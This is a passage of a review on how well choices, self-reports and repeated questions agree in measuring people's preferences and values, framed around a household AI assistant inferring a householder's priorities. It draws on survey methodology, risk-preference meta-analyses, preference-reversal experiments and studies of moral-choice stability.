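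Choices, reports and bodily measures are structurally different methods, meaning that they are not random draws from a larger pool of equivalent methods. Averaging a householder's purchases, her rating of privacy and the sweat on her palms therefore does not estimate any particular quantity. Geiser and colleagues give the example of stress measured by the hormone cortisol and by self-ratings. For such cases they recommend Eid's approach, which compares the other methods with a reference method.

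They simulated data for one trait measured by three methods, which were interchangeable in some data sets and structurally different in others, and fitted four models to each data set. The models that matched the data converged more than 99% of the time. Two models with a separate factor for every method and unrestricted loadings matched neither kind of data, but when they did converge, their fit was usually acceptable by standard measures. Acceptable fit is therefore poor evidence that a model has separated trait from method correctly.

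A poorly chosen model can also change what the trait means. Geiser and colleagues describe a study of quality of life that had one general factor and a separate factor for each area of life. The researchers dropped the mental health factor because its variance estimate was negative. This in effect made mental health the reference method, so the general factor represented mental health instead of overall quality of life.

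Researchers can avoid this by choosing the reference method beforehand. Geiser and colleagues suggest choosing the method that theory considers most valid, the one with the most direct access to the trait, or the one that differs most from the rest. These criteria may conflict when the trait is a value. For concern about privacy, an economist might consider purchases the most valid measure, while a psychologist might say that only the householder has direct access to the trait.

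*Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) describes a design that compares official records with survey answers about income from full-time, part-time and other jobs. The design allows for errors in both sources instead of treating either as the truth.

*Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (Cernat et al., 2024) applies the approach to automatic records of people's digital behaviour. These records do not depend on people's memory or their wish to look good, but they miss some devices, and people can turn the trackers off. Turning them off would be a serious problem for measuring concern for privacy, because the people who care most about it are probably the most likely to do so.

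### Repeated questions in the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey, a large survey of attitudes across Europe, runs multitrait–multimethod experiments on its own questions. The traits are opinions on related matters, and the methods are different ways of asking, such as different answer scales. The experiments use three forms of each question tested, but answering all three would tire respondents and encourage them to repeat earlier answers. The survey therefore randomly divides respondents into groups that each answer two forms, one in the main interview and the other at the end, and combines the groups' data to cover all three.

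The usual analysis follows a model by Willem Saris and Frank Andrews, and researchers have used it to estimate the quality of thousands of survey questions. It describes an answer in two steps:

answer = r × true score + random error
true score = v × trait + m × method

The true score is the average answer the person would give to this form of the question, so it includes the effect of the answer scale. When every variable is scaled to a variance of 1, r² is the reliability, v² is the share of the true score's variance that comes from the trait, and m², which equals 1 − v², is the share that comes from the method. The quality of the question is r² × v², the trait's share of the variance in the answers.

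Suppose two questions both have r = .9 and v = .9. Their quality is .81 × .81 = .66, so about a third of the variance in the answers doesn't come from the trait. If the two opinions really correlate at .50, the trait part of the answers correlates at only .66 × .50 = .33. But if both questions use the same answer scale, the shared method adds .81 × .19 = .15. The observed correlation is then .48, which is nearly right because the two distortions almost cancel. If the opinions were unrelated, the answers would still correlate at .15.

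In this model v is called the validity coefficient, but it measures something narrower than construct validity. It shows how free the answers are from the effect of a particular form of the question. An interviewer still asks all the forms on the same occasion. If someone adjusts her answers to every form to appear tolerant, the model counts that adjustment as part of her opinion.

### Separating response biases by experiment

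In *Extending the within-persons experimental design* (2019), the survey researchers Alexandru Cernat and Daniel Oberski develop the multitrait–multierror approach, a design that deliberately varies several sources of bias. It aims to separate the trait from four kinds of error: acquiescence (a tendency to agree with any statement), social desirability (a tendency to give the respectable answer), the effect of the answer scale, and random error.

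Each person answers the same question in more than one form. For example, a survey could ask a respondent whether she agrees that shops should keep less data about customers and, later, whether she agrees that they should keep more. Suppose her real position is 2 points on the side of privacy, and she shifts every answer 1 point towards agreement. She scores 3 on the first statement and 1 on the second, after researchers reverse the second scale so that a higher score means more concern for privacy. The average of the two scores, 2, is her real position, and half the difference between them, 1, is her tendency to agree.

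Her actual answers would also contain noise, so a single pair of answers can't measure her tendency precisely. With many respondents, researchers can estimate how much people differ in each tendency. They can separate other biases the same way, by changing which answer the wording makes look respectable or how many points the scale has. Randomly assigning the forms ensures that differences in their results don't come from differences between the people who received them. The design can't remove a bias that affects every form equally, because nothing in the experiment changes it.

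Cernat and Oberski applied the approach to attitudes towards immigrants in *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model* (2022). In an earlier version (2018), they found that using an 11-point scale instead of a 2-point one produced one of the largest errors. The scale affected both the reliability of the answers and the size of the social desirability bias. Biases can therefore depend on one another, so a test of one bias with one answer scale may not hold for another scale.

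*Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach* (Cernat and Oberski, 2023) tracked errors over three waves of a British panel survey. Social desirability was very stable, while the method effects had very low stability. A person who gives the respectable answer in one wave tends to do so again in the next. If an assistant asked a householder the same question every year, some of the consistency in her answers could therefore come from a stable bias. The assistant could expose that bias by changing which answer looks respectable, but not by repeating the question.

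### The same question asked of AI systems

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied the method in a study of AI systems, so only its design carries over to human values. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or having free time, in five question formats, including forced choices and requests for an exchange rate between outcomes, and repeated each measurement five times. Three models had too much missing data, so the main analysis covers the other five.

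Hung used generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, to analyse how one model's ordering of the outcomes differed from another's. Of this variation, 87.6% changed with the question format and 12.4% held across formats. Because the estimators are imprecise, they attributed an average of 27.8% to the format even in simulated data with no format effect. The observed 87.6% was higher than all 200 simulated results.

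The 87.6% excludes preferences the models share and random differences between repetitions, so it is not a share of all the variation in the answers. It also averages over very different outcomes. Differences between models in their attitude to human oversight were largely the same in every format, but Hung could not detect any stable difference between models for weight deletion.

Adding formats would improve the measurement more than repeating the same ones. Hung's coefficient for how well a model's ordering would generalise to new formats was .35. Doubling the repetitions would raise it to .38, while doubling the formats would raise it to .52. He estimates that a coefficient of .80 would take about 38 formats. That projection treats formats as interchangeable, but his results suggest that they fall into families. Averaged over the models, two formats that concerned the same choices ordered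 the outcomes almost identically (r = .99), while forced choices and a format that graded costs in words correlated at −.29.

The study is a single-author preprint from a short research sprint, and it used only written prompts. Hung planned a behavioural task but did not build it, so the results don't show whether the models' stated preferences match their behaviour.

The developers of the household assistant could use the same design with people. They would measure the same values in the same householders by several methods, more than once, and estimate how much of the difference between householders' priorities is consistent across methods. Each of Hung's prompts began a new conversation, but people remember what they said, so the developers would need to leave enough time between repetitions that householders don't simply repeat their earlier answers.

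## Do choices and self-reports of the same preference agree?

Choices and self-reports agree only weakly on risk preference (a person's appetite for risk), the case researchers have studied most. Economists include it in standard models of choice, and psychologists, economists and epidemiologists have measured it in hundreds of ways.

In economics, a utility function converts an amount of money into a score for how good it is to have, and risk preference is the shape of that function. One common form is u(x) = x^a. Someone with a = 1 values a gamble at its average payout, and someone with a lower a will accept less than that to avoid the gamble. Suppose the householder is offered a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing, and the smallest sure amount she would take instead is 40 dollars. Then 40^a = 0.5 × 100^a, which gives a ≈ 0.76. Her assistant could use this figure to decide whether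 to buy an extended warranty. It could also ask her how willing she is to take risks.

Researchers sort measures of risk preference into three groups. **Stated attitudes** are answers to questions such as "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" **Reported frequency** is how often people say they smoke, drink, gamble or speed. **Choice tasks** have people choose between gambles or play a game with money at stake. In one game, each pump of a virtual balloon earns money, but the player loses the money from that balloon if it bursts.

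### Thirty-nine measures in the same people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in daylong sessions in Basel and Berlin. The set included 22 measures of stated attitudes, eight of reported frequency and nine from choice tasks. Seven of the eight tasks paid participants according to their choices. The average correlations, after controlling for age, sex and study site, were:

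| | Stated attitudes | Reported frequency | Choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitudes | .20 | | |
| Reported frequency | .13 | .18 | |
| Choice tasks | .06 | .03 | .08 |

The choice tasks hardly agreed with the self-reports or with one another. Frey and colleagues also ranked the participants on each task by how much risk they took, then averaged each person's ranks. The averages were almost as close together as averages of random ranks would be. If the tasks had agreed, the averages would have been more spread out, because the same people would have tended to rank high on every task.

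To look for a general appetite for risk, the researchers fitted a model in which a measure can depend on one general factor and on narrower factors unrelated to it, such as health or recreation. The model explained 31% of the variance in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was related to stated attitudes and to the reported frequency of risky behavior, but little or not at all to the choice tasks. With a stricter rule for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, and none came from a choice task.

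The general factor was very stable. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on it correlated .85 with their earlier scores. The average retest correlation was .68 for stated attitudes, .65 for reported frequency and .46 for choice tasks.

The factor's stability does not show that it is a preference, because everything that contributes much to it is a self-report, and it could partly reflect a lasting habit of describing oneself as bold or careful. Cernat and Oberski found that a tendency to give respectable answers can also persist for years. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. Self-reports of impulsivity correlate at about .5 with reports from people who know the person, while choice tasks correlate with those reports at only about .1. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predict outcomes such as drug use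 and financial security better than tasks do. This makes it unlikely that self-reports of risk preference are mere bias, although people who know the person may partly repeat what that person has told them.

### The same comparison in 57 samples

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on risk preference from 33 long-running surveys, with 57 samples, 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Most measures were stated attitudes or reported frequencies, because choice tasks take longer and cost more to run.

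Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates error from real changes in people's appetite for risk:

r(t) = reliability × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)]

Here r(t) is the correlation between two measurements t years apart, c is the share of the reliable variation that can change, and s is how stable the changeable part is from one year to the next. At t = 0 the bracket equals 1, so the reliability is the predicted correlation for an immediate retest. With a reliability of .60, c = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the correlation would fall to about .40 after five years, even if the measure became no noisier.

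The first two columns of figures below are their estimates. The last column is the average correlation within each group divided by the group's reliability, which is Spearman's correction for two equally reliable measures.

| | Reliability | Average correlation within the group | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitudes | .61 | .41 | .67 |
| Reported frequency | .60 | .21 | .35 |
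| Choice tasks | .25 | .20 | .80 |

The reliability of reported frequency varied widely by area, from .91 for smoking to .18 for ethical matters. Choice tasks were unreliable in every area; their highest reliability was .33, for investment tasks.

The average correlation was .17 across all pairs of measures, and about .1 or less for pairs from different groups. If scores follow a bell curve, two measures with a correlation of .1 would agree on whether someone is above or below average for about 53 people in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Frey and colleagues note that financial companies often use questionnaires to assess clients' risk preference before selling them products. A company that switched to a choice task would sort many clients differently.

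Average correlations between measures ranged from about −.2 to .8, depending on the kinds of measure and the areas of life they covered. Bagaïni and colleagues found that whether two measures concerned the same area, such as smoking or investment, explained 11.2% of the variation in the correlations, and whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5%. In a multitrait–multimethod matrix, the area of life roughly corresponds to the trait and the kind of measure to the method.

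### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Choice tasks are so unreliable that noise alone would keep their correlations with other measures low. With reliabilities of .61 for stated attitudes and .25 for choice tasks, two measures of the same trait would correlate at only √(.61 × .25) = .39. The observed correlation is about .1, roughly a quarter of that. Correcting it for unreliability gives .1 / .39 = .26, so stated attitudes and choice tasks would share about 7% of their variance if both were free of noise. Two measures that correlate at .26 would agree on whether a person is above average about 58% of the time.

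Stated attitudes and reported frequency allow a clearer comparison because both are fairly reliable. Their correlation is also about .1 at most, and correcting for unreliability raises it only to .17, so noise can't be the main reason the two measures disagree.

In the analysis of what makes pairs agree, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations, so Bagaïni and colleagues conclude that poor reliability is not the main cause of the disagreement. This is consistent with the rise from .1 to .26, because that correction concerns a single correlation, while the 1% describes whether more reliable pairs agree better than less reliable ones. If the true correlations are low, better reliability raises the observed correlations only slightly. For example, raising the reliability of both measures from .25 to .60 would raise the observed correlation from .23 to .54 if the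 true correlation were .9, but only from .05 to .12 if it were .2.

The 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full analysis explained only 27.6% of the variation in the correlations. The analysis also treated the effect of reliability on a correlation as additive, whereas it is multiplicative in Spearman's formula.

Noise may matter more when choice tasks disagree with each other. The corrected correlation of .80 in the table suggests that the tasks in these surveys measure much the same thing, but very unreliably. However, their reliability could plausibly be anywhere from .17 to .34, which would put the corrected correlation anywhere from .59 to an impossible 1.18. The Basel and Berlin data suggest much less agreement, since dividing the correlation of .08 by the reliability of .46 gives only .17. One likely reason is that those tasks were more varied and included the balloon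 game as well as lotteries. Frey and colleagues did find a narrow factor that several lottery tasks shared.

The gap between choice tasks and self-reports remained after every correlation in the study's own data was corrected for unreliability. Some corrected correlations were so inflated that they were not used to estimate factors.

### Averaging repeated choices

If noise is the problem, asking people to make more choices should help. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*, tested this using choices with unclear odds. In some, two forecasters gave the same vague estimate of the chance of winning $100, such as 30% to 70%. In others, each gave a precise estimate, but the two estimates conflicted.

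Participants did three tasks. In the first, they chose between a gamble with vague odds and one with conflicting odds. In the second, a series of choices narrowed down the sure amount of money they considered as good as an uncertain gamble. The third used the same procedure to find the precise chance of winning they considered as good as the uncertain gamble. Someone who dislikes unclear odds should settle for a low amount in the second task and a low chance in the third.

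In the first experiment, 302 participants did each task once, and the correlations between tasks ranged from −.06 to .29. In the second, 268 people repeated the tasks after nine days. Their retest correlations were .50 and .56 for the sure amounts, .20 and .24 for the equivalent chances, and .26 for the direct choice.

The third experiment averaged seven versions of each task. The correlation between sure amounts and equivalent chances was now between .36 and .67, and the equivalent chances became much more repeatable, with retest correlations of .50 to .61. For vague gambles about money, correcting for the remaining noise raises the first-session correlation from .45 to .75. Much of the earlier disagreement between these two tasks therefore seems to have been noise.

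The direct choice between the two gambles still agreed poorly with the other tasks, at .09 to .36. This may be partly because the comparison required subtracting one sure amount, or one equivalent chance, from another, and the difference between two noisy scores is often noisier than either score. The other two tasks also share the narrowing procedure, so some of their agreement with each other could come from the method.

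Zhu and colleagues also tested whether risk preference could instead explain how closely the two tasks agreed. The sure amount a person accepts depends on her dislike of risk in general as well as her dislike of unclear odds, but the equivalent chance should not depend on her dislike of risk in general. In the first experiment's gambles for gains, the sure amounts correlated with a separate risk task at .35 and .31, and the equivalent chances did not. But controlling for risk preference barely changed the agreement between the two tasks.

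Zhu and colleagues show that repetition can make the results of similar choice tasks agree more closely. They did not compare the tasks with self-reports, so the study doesn't show that repetition would bring choices closer to what people say about themselves. The participants also received a flat fee, so their choices had no financial consequences.

A task can also be too noisy to measure one person's preference but accurate enough to estimate a population's average. In the second experiment, the equivalent chance for vague gambles averaged 45.0% in the first session and 44.3% in the second, although individuals' scores in the two sessions correlated at only .20. An insurer could use such a task to estimate its customers' average attitude to unclear odds, but the household assistant could not rely on it to estimate the householder's.

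### Competing explanations

The measures may capture different things. Economists usually define risk as variation in monetary outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that could do harm. Someone who smokes and also insures her phone is inconsistent only if these are the same kind of risk. Bagaïni and colleagues also consider the gap between intentions and behaviour, since stated attitudes concern intentions, while reported frequency and choice tasks concern behaviour. If that gap explained the disagreement, reported frequency should agree well with choice tasks, but that pair had the lowest correlation in the Basel and Berlin data.

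Another possibility is that choice tasks suppress the differences between people. A task with fixed rules, stated odds and few permitted responses may lead people to behave similarly, much as a red light makes both cautious and reckless drivers stop. Frey and colleagues found that scores on choice tasks varied about as much as stated attitudes, relative to their averages (.30 and .32). This is evidence against a strong version of the explanation, but a weaker version could still hold because some of the variation in task scores is noise.

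Choice tasks may also measure skill with numbers. Comparing a 40% chance of 190 dollars with a sure 80 dollars takes arithmetic, and people may choose the sure amount because they find the arithmetic hard. In the Basel and Berlin data, numeracy weakly predicted a greater preference for risky lotteries. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found small positive correlations of numeracy and working memory with self-reported risk tolerance. On average, neither ability correlated with risk tolerance in choice tasks, but the correlations varied widely from task to task. If skill with numbers raises apparent risk tolerance in one task and lowers it in another, results from the two tasks will agree less. The correlations with self-reports are too small for numeracy to explain most of the gap between choices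 and self-reports.

How often people report taking a risk depends on their opportunities as well as their appetite for risk. A person without a car can't drive recklessly even if she wants to, and a heavy smoker may be addicted rather than fond of risk. The householder's purchases are limited as evidence in the same way. Choice tasks avoid this problem by offering everyone the same options.

Low stakes could also explain some of the weakness, if participants don't take small payments seriously, but Frey and colleagues point out that stated attitudes were more consistent with no money at stake. They suggest that people answer questions about their attitudes by recalling typical episodes from their lives, which would give different questions a common basis. A choice task instead prompts a decision on the spot, and its wording and layout may shape the preference it is supposed to reveal. This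 would fit with preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* (Tisdall, Frey and colleagues, 2020) found that links between brain activity and risk taking also changed with the measure.

Self-reports can still help predict choices with money at stake. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, asked 304 adults how likely they were to take risks in six areas of life. Each person then made 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, and played one of those choices for money. A general risk attitude, estimated from all six areas, was a better predictor of how much extra average payout people demanded for gambling than the attitude specific to investing. A financial adviser might therefore learn more from a client's attitudes to risk across her life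 than from her attitude to investing alone. Reeck and colleagues revised their model of the questionnaire answers after the model's first version fitted poorly, so the finding needs testing on new data.

Both sides of that comparison combined many responses, whereas many of the studies behind the average of .1 compared a single survey question with a short task. This suggests that the assistant should pool many of the householder's choices and many of their answers before comparing the two.

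### Generosity in games and in the street

Risk preference might be an unusually difficult case. Economists also use games to measure social preferences, such as generosity and trust. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared such games with self-reports and with behaviour outside the laboratory in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants rated how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity. In the second session, they played seven games for money. In the simplest game, one player decides how to split 10 pounds with an anonymous partner, who has no say.

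The third session was a decoy in which participants did an unrelated task, received 30 pounds in notes and coins, and left. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five favours: to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

Decisions in the games correlated with one another, in some cases above .4. Three of the eight kinds of decision also correlated significantly with self-reported helpfulness, but none of these correlations exceeded .2. Only one of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce. Those 48 correlations don't involve self-reports, so a gap between what people say and what they do can't fully explain the weak results.

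However, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Each favour involved only 44 to 73 people, and some game decisions came from only half the participants. With 50 people, a true correlation of .14 would reach significance only about one time in six. Each person also faced just one favour, a very short test of generosity. Of those asked to carry boxes, 88% agreed, which left little variation for the games to predict.

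Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez added a meta-analysis of earlier research when they published the study in 2019. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was .14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. They had earlier warned that researchers tend to submit, and journals to publish, positive results, so the true average may be lower. These findings make a weak link more likely than none, but it is about as weak as the links between different measures of risk preference.

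### Value questionnaires and everyday behaviour

People's answers to questionnaires about broad values match their behaviour more closely for some values than for others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's answers to a value questionnaire with how often they, or people close to them, said they did things that express each value. The answers were strongly related to behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderately for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weakly for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

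Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain part of the difference. Almost everyone helps a colleague who asks, including people who care little about helping, so helping is weak evidence of how much someone values benevolence. Fewer people feel pressure to seek out novelty, so those who seek it out probably want to. The 88% who carried boxes in London may likewise have included many who did not want to help.

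Some of the stronger relations may be partly due to method, since a person who reports both her values and her behaviour can make the two agree. Reports from a partner or friend reduce this problem, though they still depend on memory and impressions. The household assistant has receipts, which don't depend on either. By the same reasoning about norms, it would learn more about the householder's concern for the environment from what she buys when nobody is watching than from the reusable bags she takes to a shop where everyone brings their own.

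## Does disagreement mean noise, a faulty method or no settled preference?

Two methods can give different answers about the same preference for three reasons. The person may have a steady preference that the methods measure noisily. One method may bias answers in a particular direction. Or the person may have no settled preference and form a new answer on the spot for each method. Collecting more answers would fix only the noise. Researchers have argued about these explanations for more than fifty years, mostly using experiments with gambles.

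### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars

The average payouts are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A student who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they asked more for the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time.

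Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to how people set prices. Someone pricing the riskier bet starts from the 16 dollars she could win and adjusts downwards, usually too little. For the safer bet she starts from 4 dollars, which needs hardly any adjustment. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the relative size of the possible wins correlated .55 with how many people priced the riskier bet higher, but −.03 with how many chose the safer bet. The difference in possible losses affected choices but not prices. One student said the two tasks gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

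They also tested whether noise alone could produce the reversals. In their model, a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, reports the wrong preference with probability r when choosing, and with probability s when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

choose safer, price riskier higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)
choose riskier, price safer higher = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

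If p is 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. No other value of p fits the data either, because solving the model's equations gives p(1 − p) = .295, and this product can't exceed .25. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore rejected noise as the sole cause, although their model assumes that every student makes errors at the same rates, no matter how close in value he finds the two bets.

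The reversals also occurred with money at stake. In a third experiment, 14 carefully instructed students played the bets for real and priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Economists were sceptical of preference reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals survived the changes in method. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had some people price gambles repeatedly in an auction and others price them repeatedly on their own. The two groups' results were similar in the first round,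 but by the fifth the auction had reduced reversals. This suggests that the auction mattered as well as the practice.

### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

Standard theories of choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking about a preference give the same answer. People violate this assumption when they choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes from such reversals and similar findings that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had. He also asks in what sense a preference between the two bets exists when choosing and pricing rank them differently.

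A constructed preference need not be random. The students in the first experiment reversed their preferences in a predictable direction, because each task led most of them to think in the same way. Repeating one task might therefore give consistent answers that hold only for that task.

Some constructed preferences appear to be temporary. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they make a decision, but the shifts had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They infer that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them later. But the preferences returned to a baseline, so something about them lasted longer than the decision.

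The political scientist Philip Converse described a more extreme case in the 1960s. He analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The answers to one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, fitted a model in which a minority had a firm opinion and everyone else answered at random. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes.

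Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish non-attitudes from weak opinions. Suppose that 20% of people have a firm opinion on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin each time. Then 60% will give the same answer twice. The figure is also 60% if each person gives the answer they lean towards 72% of the time. Ten interviews would separate the two cases, because about 20% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case but only about 4% would in the second.

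### How unequal noise can imitate a change of preference

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that reversals need not mean preferences are unstable. Earlier researchers usually compared the share of people who chose the safer option with the share whose valuations favoured it. These shares should match if preferences are stable and the choice and valuation tasks are equally noisy, but there is no particular reason to expect equal noise.

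Suppose 100 householders all value a gamble at exactly 16 dollars. The values they state follow a bell curve around 16 dollars with a standard deviation of 2 dollars, but when they choose, they act as if the gamble's value followed a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 dollars. The table shows how many householders would favour a sure amount over the gamble.

| Sure amount offered | Choose the sure amount | State a value below the sure amount |
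|---|---|---|
| 14 dollars | 31 | 16 |
| 16 dollars | 50 | 50 |
| 18 dollars | 69 | 84 |

The householders seem more cautious when they choose than when they state a value if the sure amount is 14 dollars, and less cautious if it is 18 dollars. Their preference is the same in both cases, and the shares match only when the sure amount equals the gamble's true value.

Noise like this moves the share choosing an option towards 50% but not past it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the same holds in a population with varied preferences if the preferences and the noise are symmetric and the noise is unrelated to the preferences. Under those assumptions, if most people chose the safer option in one task but most chose the riskier option in the other, that would be evidence against stable preferences.

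If noise can differ between people with different preferences, it can produce opposite majorities in choices and valuations. Suppose half the householders prefer the sure amount and always choose it, but state values so erratically that only half their valuations favour it. The other half prefer the gamble and always value it more highly, but choose at random. Then 75% of householders choose the sure amount, but only 25% of valuations favour it.

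O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two sets of existing data: 323 experiments from earlier research, nearly all of it on preference reversals, and 424 experiments from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. In 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing. The usual test, which requires the same share of people to favour the safer option in both tasks, rejected stable preferences in 67% of the first set and 55% of the second.

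The shares were on opposite sides of 50% in 45% of the experiments in the first set and 23% of those in the second. After allowing for chance, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in only 20% and 12%. Between 80 and 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions they used for data of this kind.

This is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the test misses many real differences. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would pass it, even though 51% of choices and only 12% of price comparisons favoured the safer bet, because 51% is too close to half to count as a majority. The students could have preferred the riskier bet and chosen almost at random. Yet they rated their preference for the chosen bet at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high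 when their prices later contradicted their choices. People who choose at random would probably not report such strong preferences.

### Linking each person's choices and valuations

The two recent studies allowed a more powerful test, because O'Donoghue and colleagues could compare each person's choices with the same person's valuations. They formed 84 groupings. In each, people valued one lottery and also chose between it and several alternatives. They then estimated the average preference separately from the choices and from the valuations. This required stronger assumptions, including that preferences and noise follow bell curves and that the noise in one task is unrelated to the noise in the other.

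Average caution differed significantly between choices and valuations in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) by one estimation method and 69 (82%) by the other. But the differences had no consistent direction. Choices implied more caution than valuations in 54% of the groupings by one method and 48% by the other. People tended to be more cautious in choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, but more cautious in valuations when the lottery had three outcomes. Comparisons between two lotteries showed no clear tendency.

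Another comparison shows why linked data are more informative. Suppose the average valuation of a gamble is 16 dollars and one person values it at 14. Part of her low figure is probably noise, so her true value is likely to be between 14 and 16. Given a choice between the gamble and 14 dollars for sure, she should choose the gamble more often than not. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked at 1,748 cases in which the alternative was below the average valuation but about equal to the person's own. People chose the safer option in 55% of them. If their preferences were stable with this kind of noise, we would expect them to choose it less than half the time.

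Each rejection could reflect a failed assumption instead of a problem with the preferences, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. A bell curve would require individual valuations to be symmetric around their mean, but their median was $2.77 above it.

The results also do not suggest that people had no preferences. In the combined data from the two studies, people chose the safer option 36% of the time when it was worth less than the average valuation and 65% of the time when it was worth more. In the middle half of the groupings, the estimated correlation between choices and valuations across people was between .31 and .42, and removing noise could only raise it. Choices and valuations agreed more closely than choice tasks and self-reports do, but they had the advantage of concerning the same lotteries.

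Even a real difference between the averages doesn't show whether people lack a settled preference or one task is biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe both interpretations in earlier research. Psychologists who study preference reversals tend to doubt that stable preferences exist. Economists who compare single choices with price lists tend to assume that preferences are stable and that one method is faulty, and some treat single choices as the gold standard.

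### Changing answers about who should get a kidney

Gambles for small sums might not matter enough for people to have firm preferences about them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested the stability of answers to a more serious question, which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, and in the second of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a question and repeat a remembered answer.

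The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In each study, almost everyone agreed on the answer to three of the repeated questions. The other three were meant to be controversial. One of these in the second study compared two patients. The first would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and cared for an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no elderly dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient was chosen 53% of the time.

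Participants almost never changed their answers to the easy questions. On the controversial ones in the second study, they departed from their more frequent answer 12 to 14% of the time. In the first study they did so 5 to 10% of the time, but only one of its three questions proved controversial. Boerstler and colleagues give the range for controversial questions as about 10 to 18% in their abstract and 10 to 15% in their discussion. Two answers from the same person would conflict more often than these figures suggest. Someone who departs from her more frequent answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time.

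Participants also varied widely in how consistently they answered. On each controversial question in the second study, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, three or four split their answers almost evenly, and most of the rest were in between. This looks more like preferences of different strengths than a clean division between firm opinions and random answers.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for three possible causes:

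- **Haste.** Unstable answers took longer than stable ones, with medians of 8 and 6 seconds, so hurrying is an unlikely cause.
- **Too much to compare.** The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain the changes. One easy question involved five differences, as many as each controversial question in the second study, and its answers were 99% stable.
- **Close calls.** From each participant's answers, the researchers estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. On controversial questions, the larger the gap between a participant's scores for the two patients, the more stable the answers (a correlation of .43).

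The noisy choice rule used in inverse reinforcement learning would predict the last finding, since a small difference in reward puts the probability of choosing either option near 50%. But the evidence is only correlational, and the weights and stability figures come partly from the same answers. A person may also be indifferent between two patients, which is a settled view even if their answers vary.

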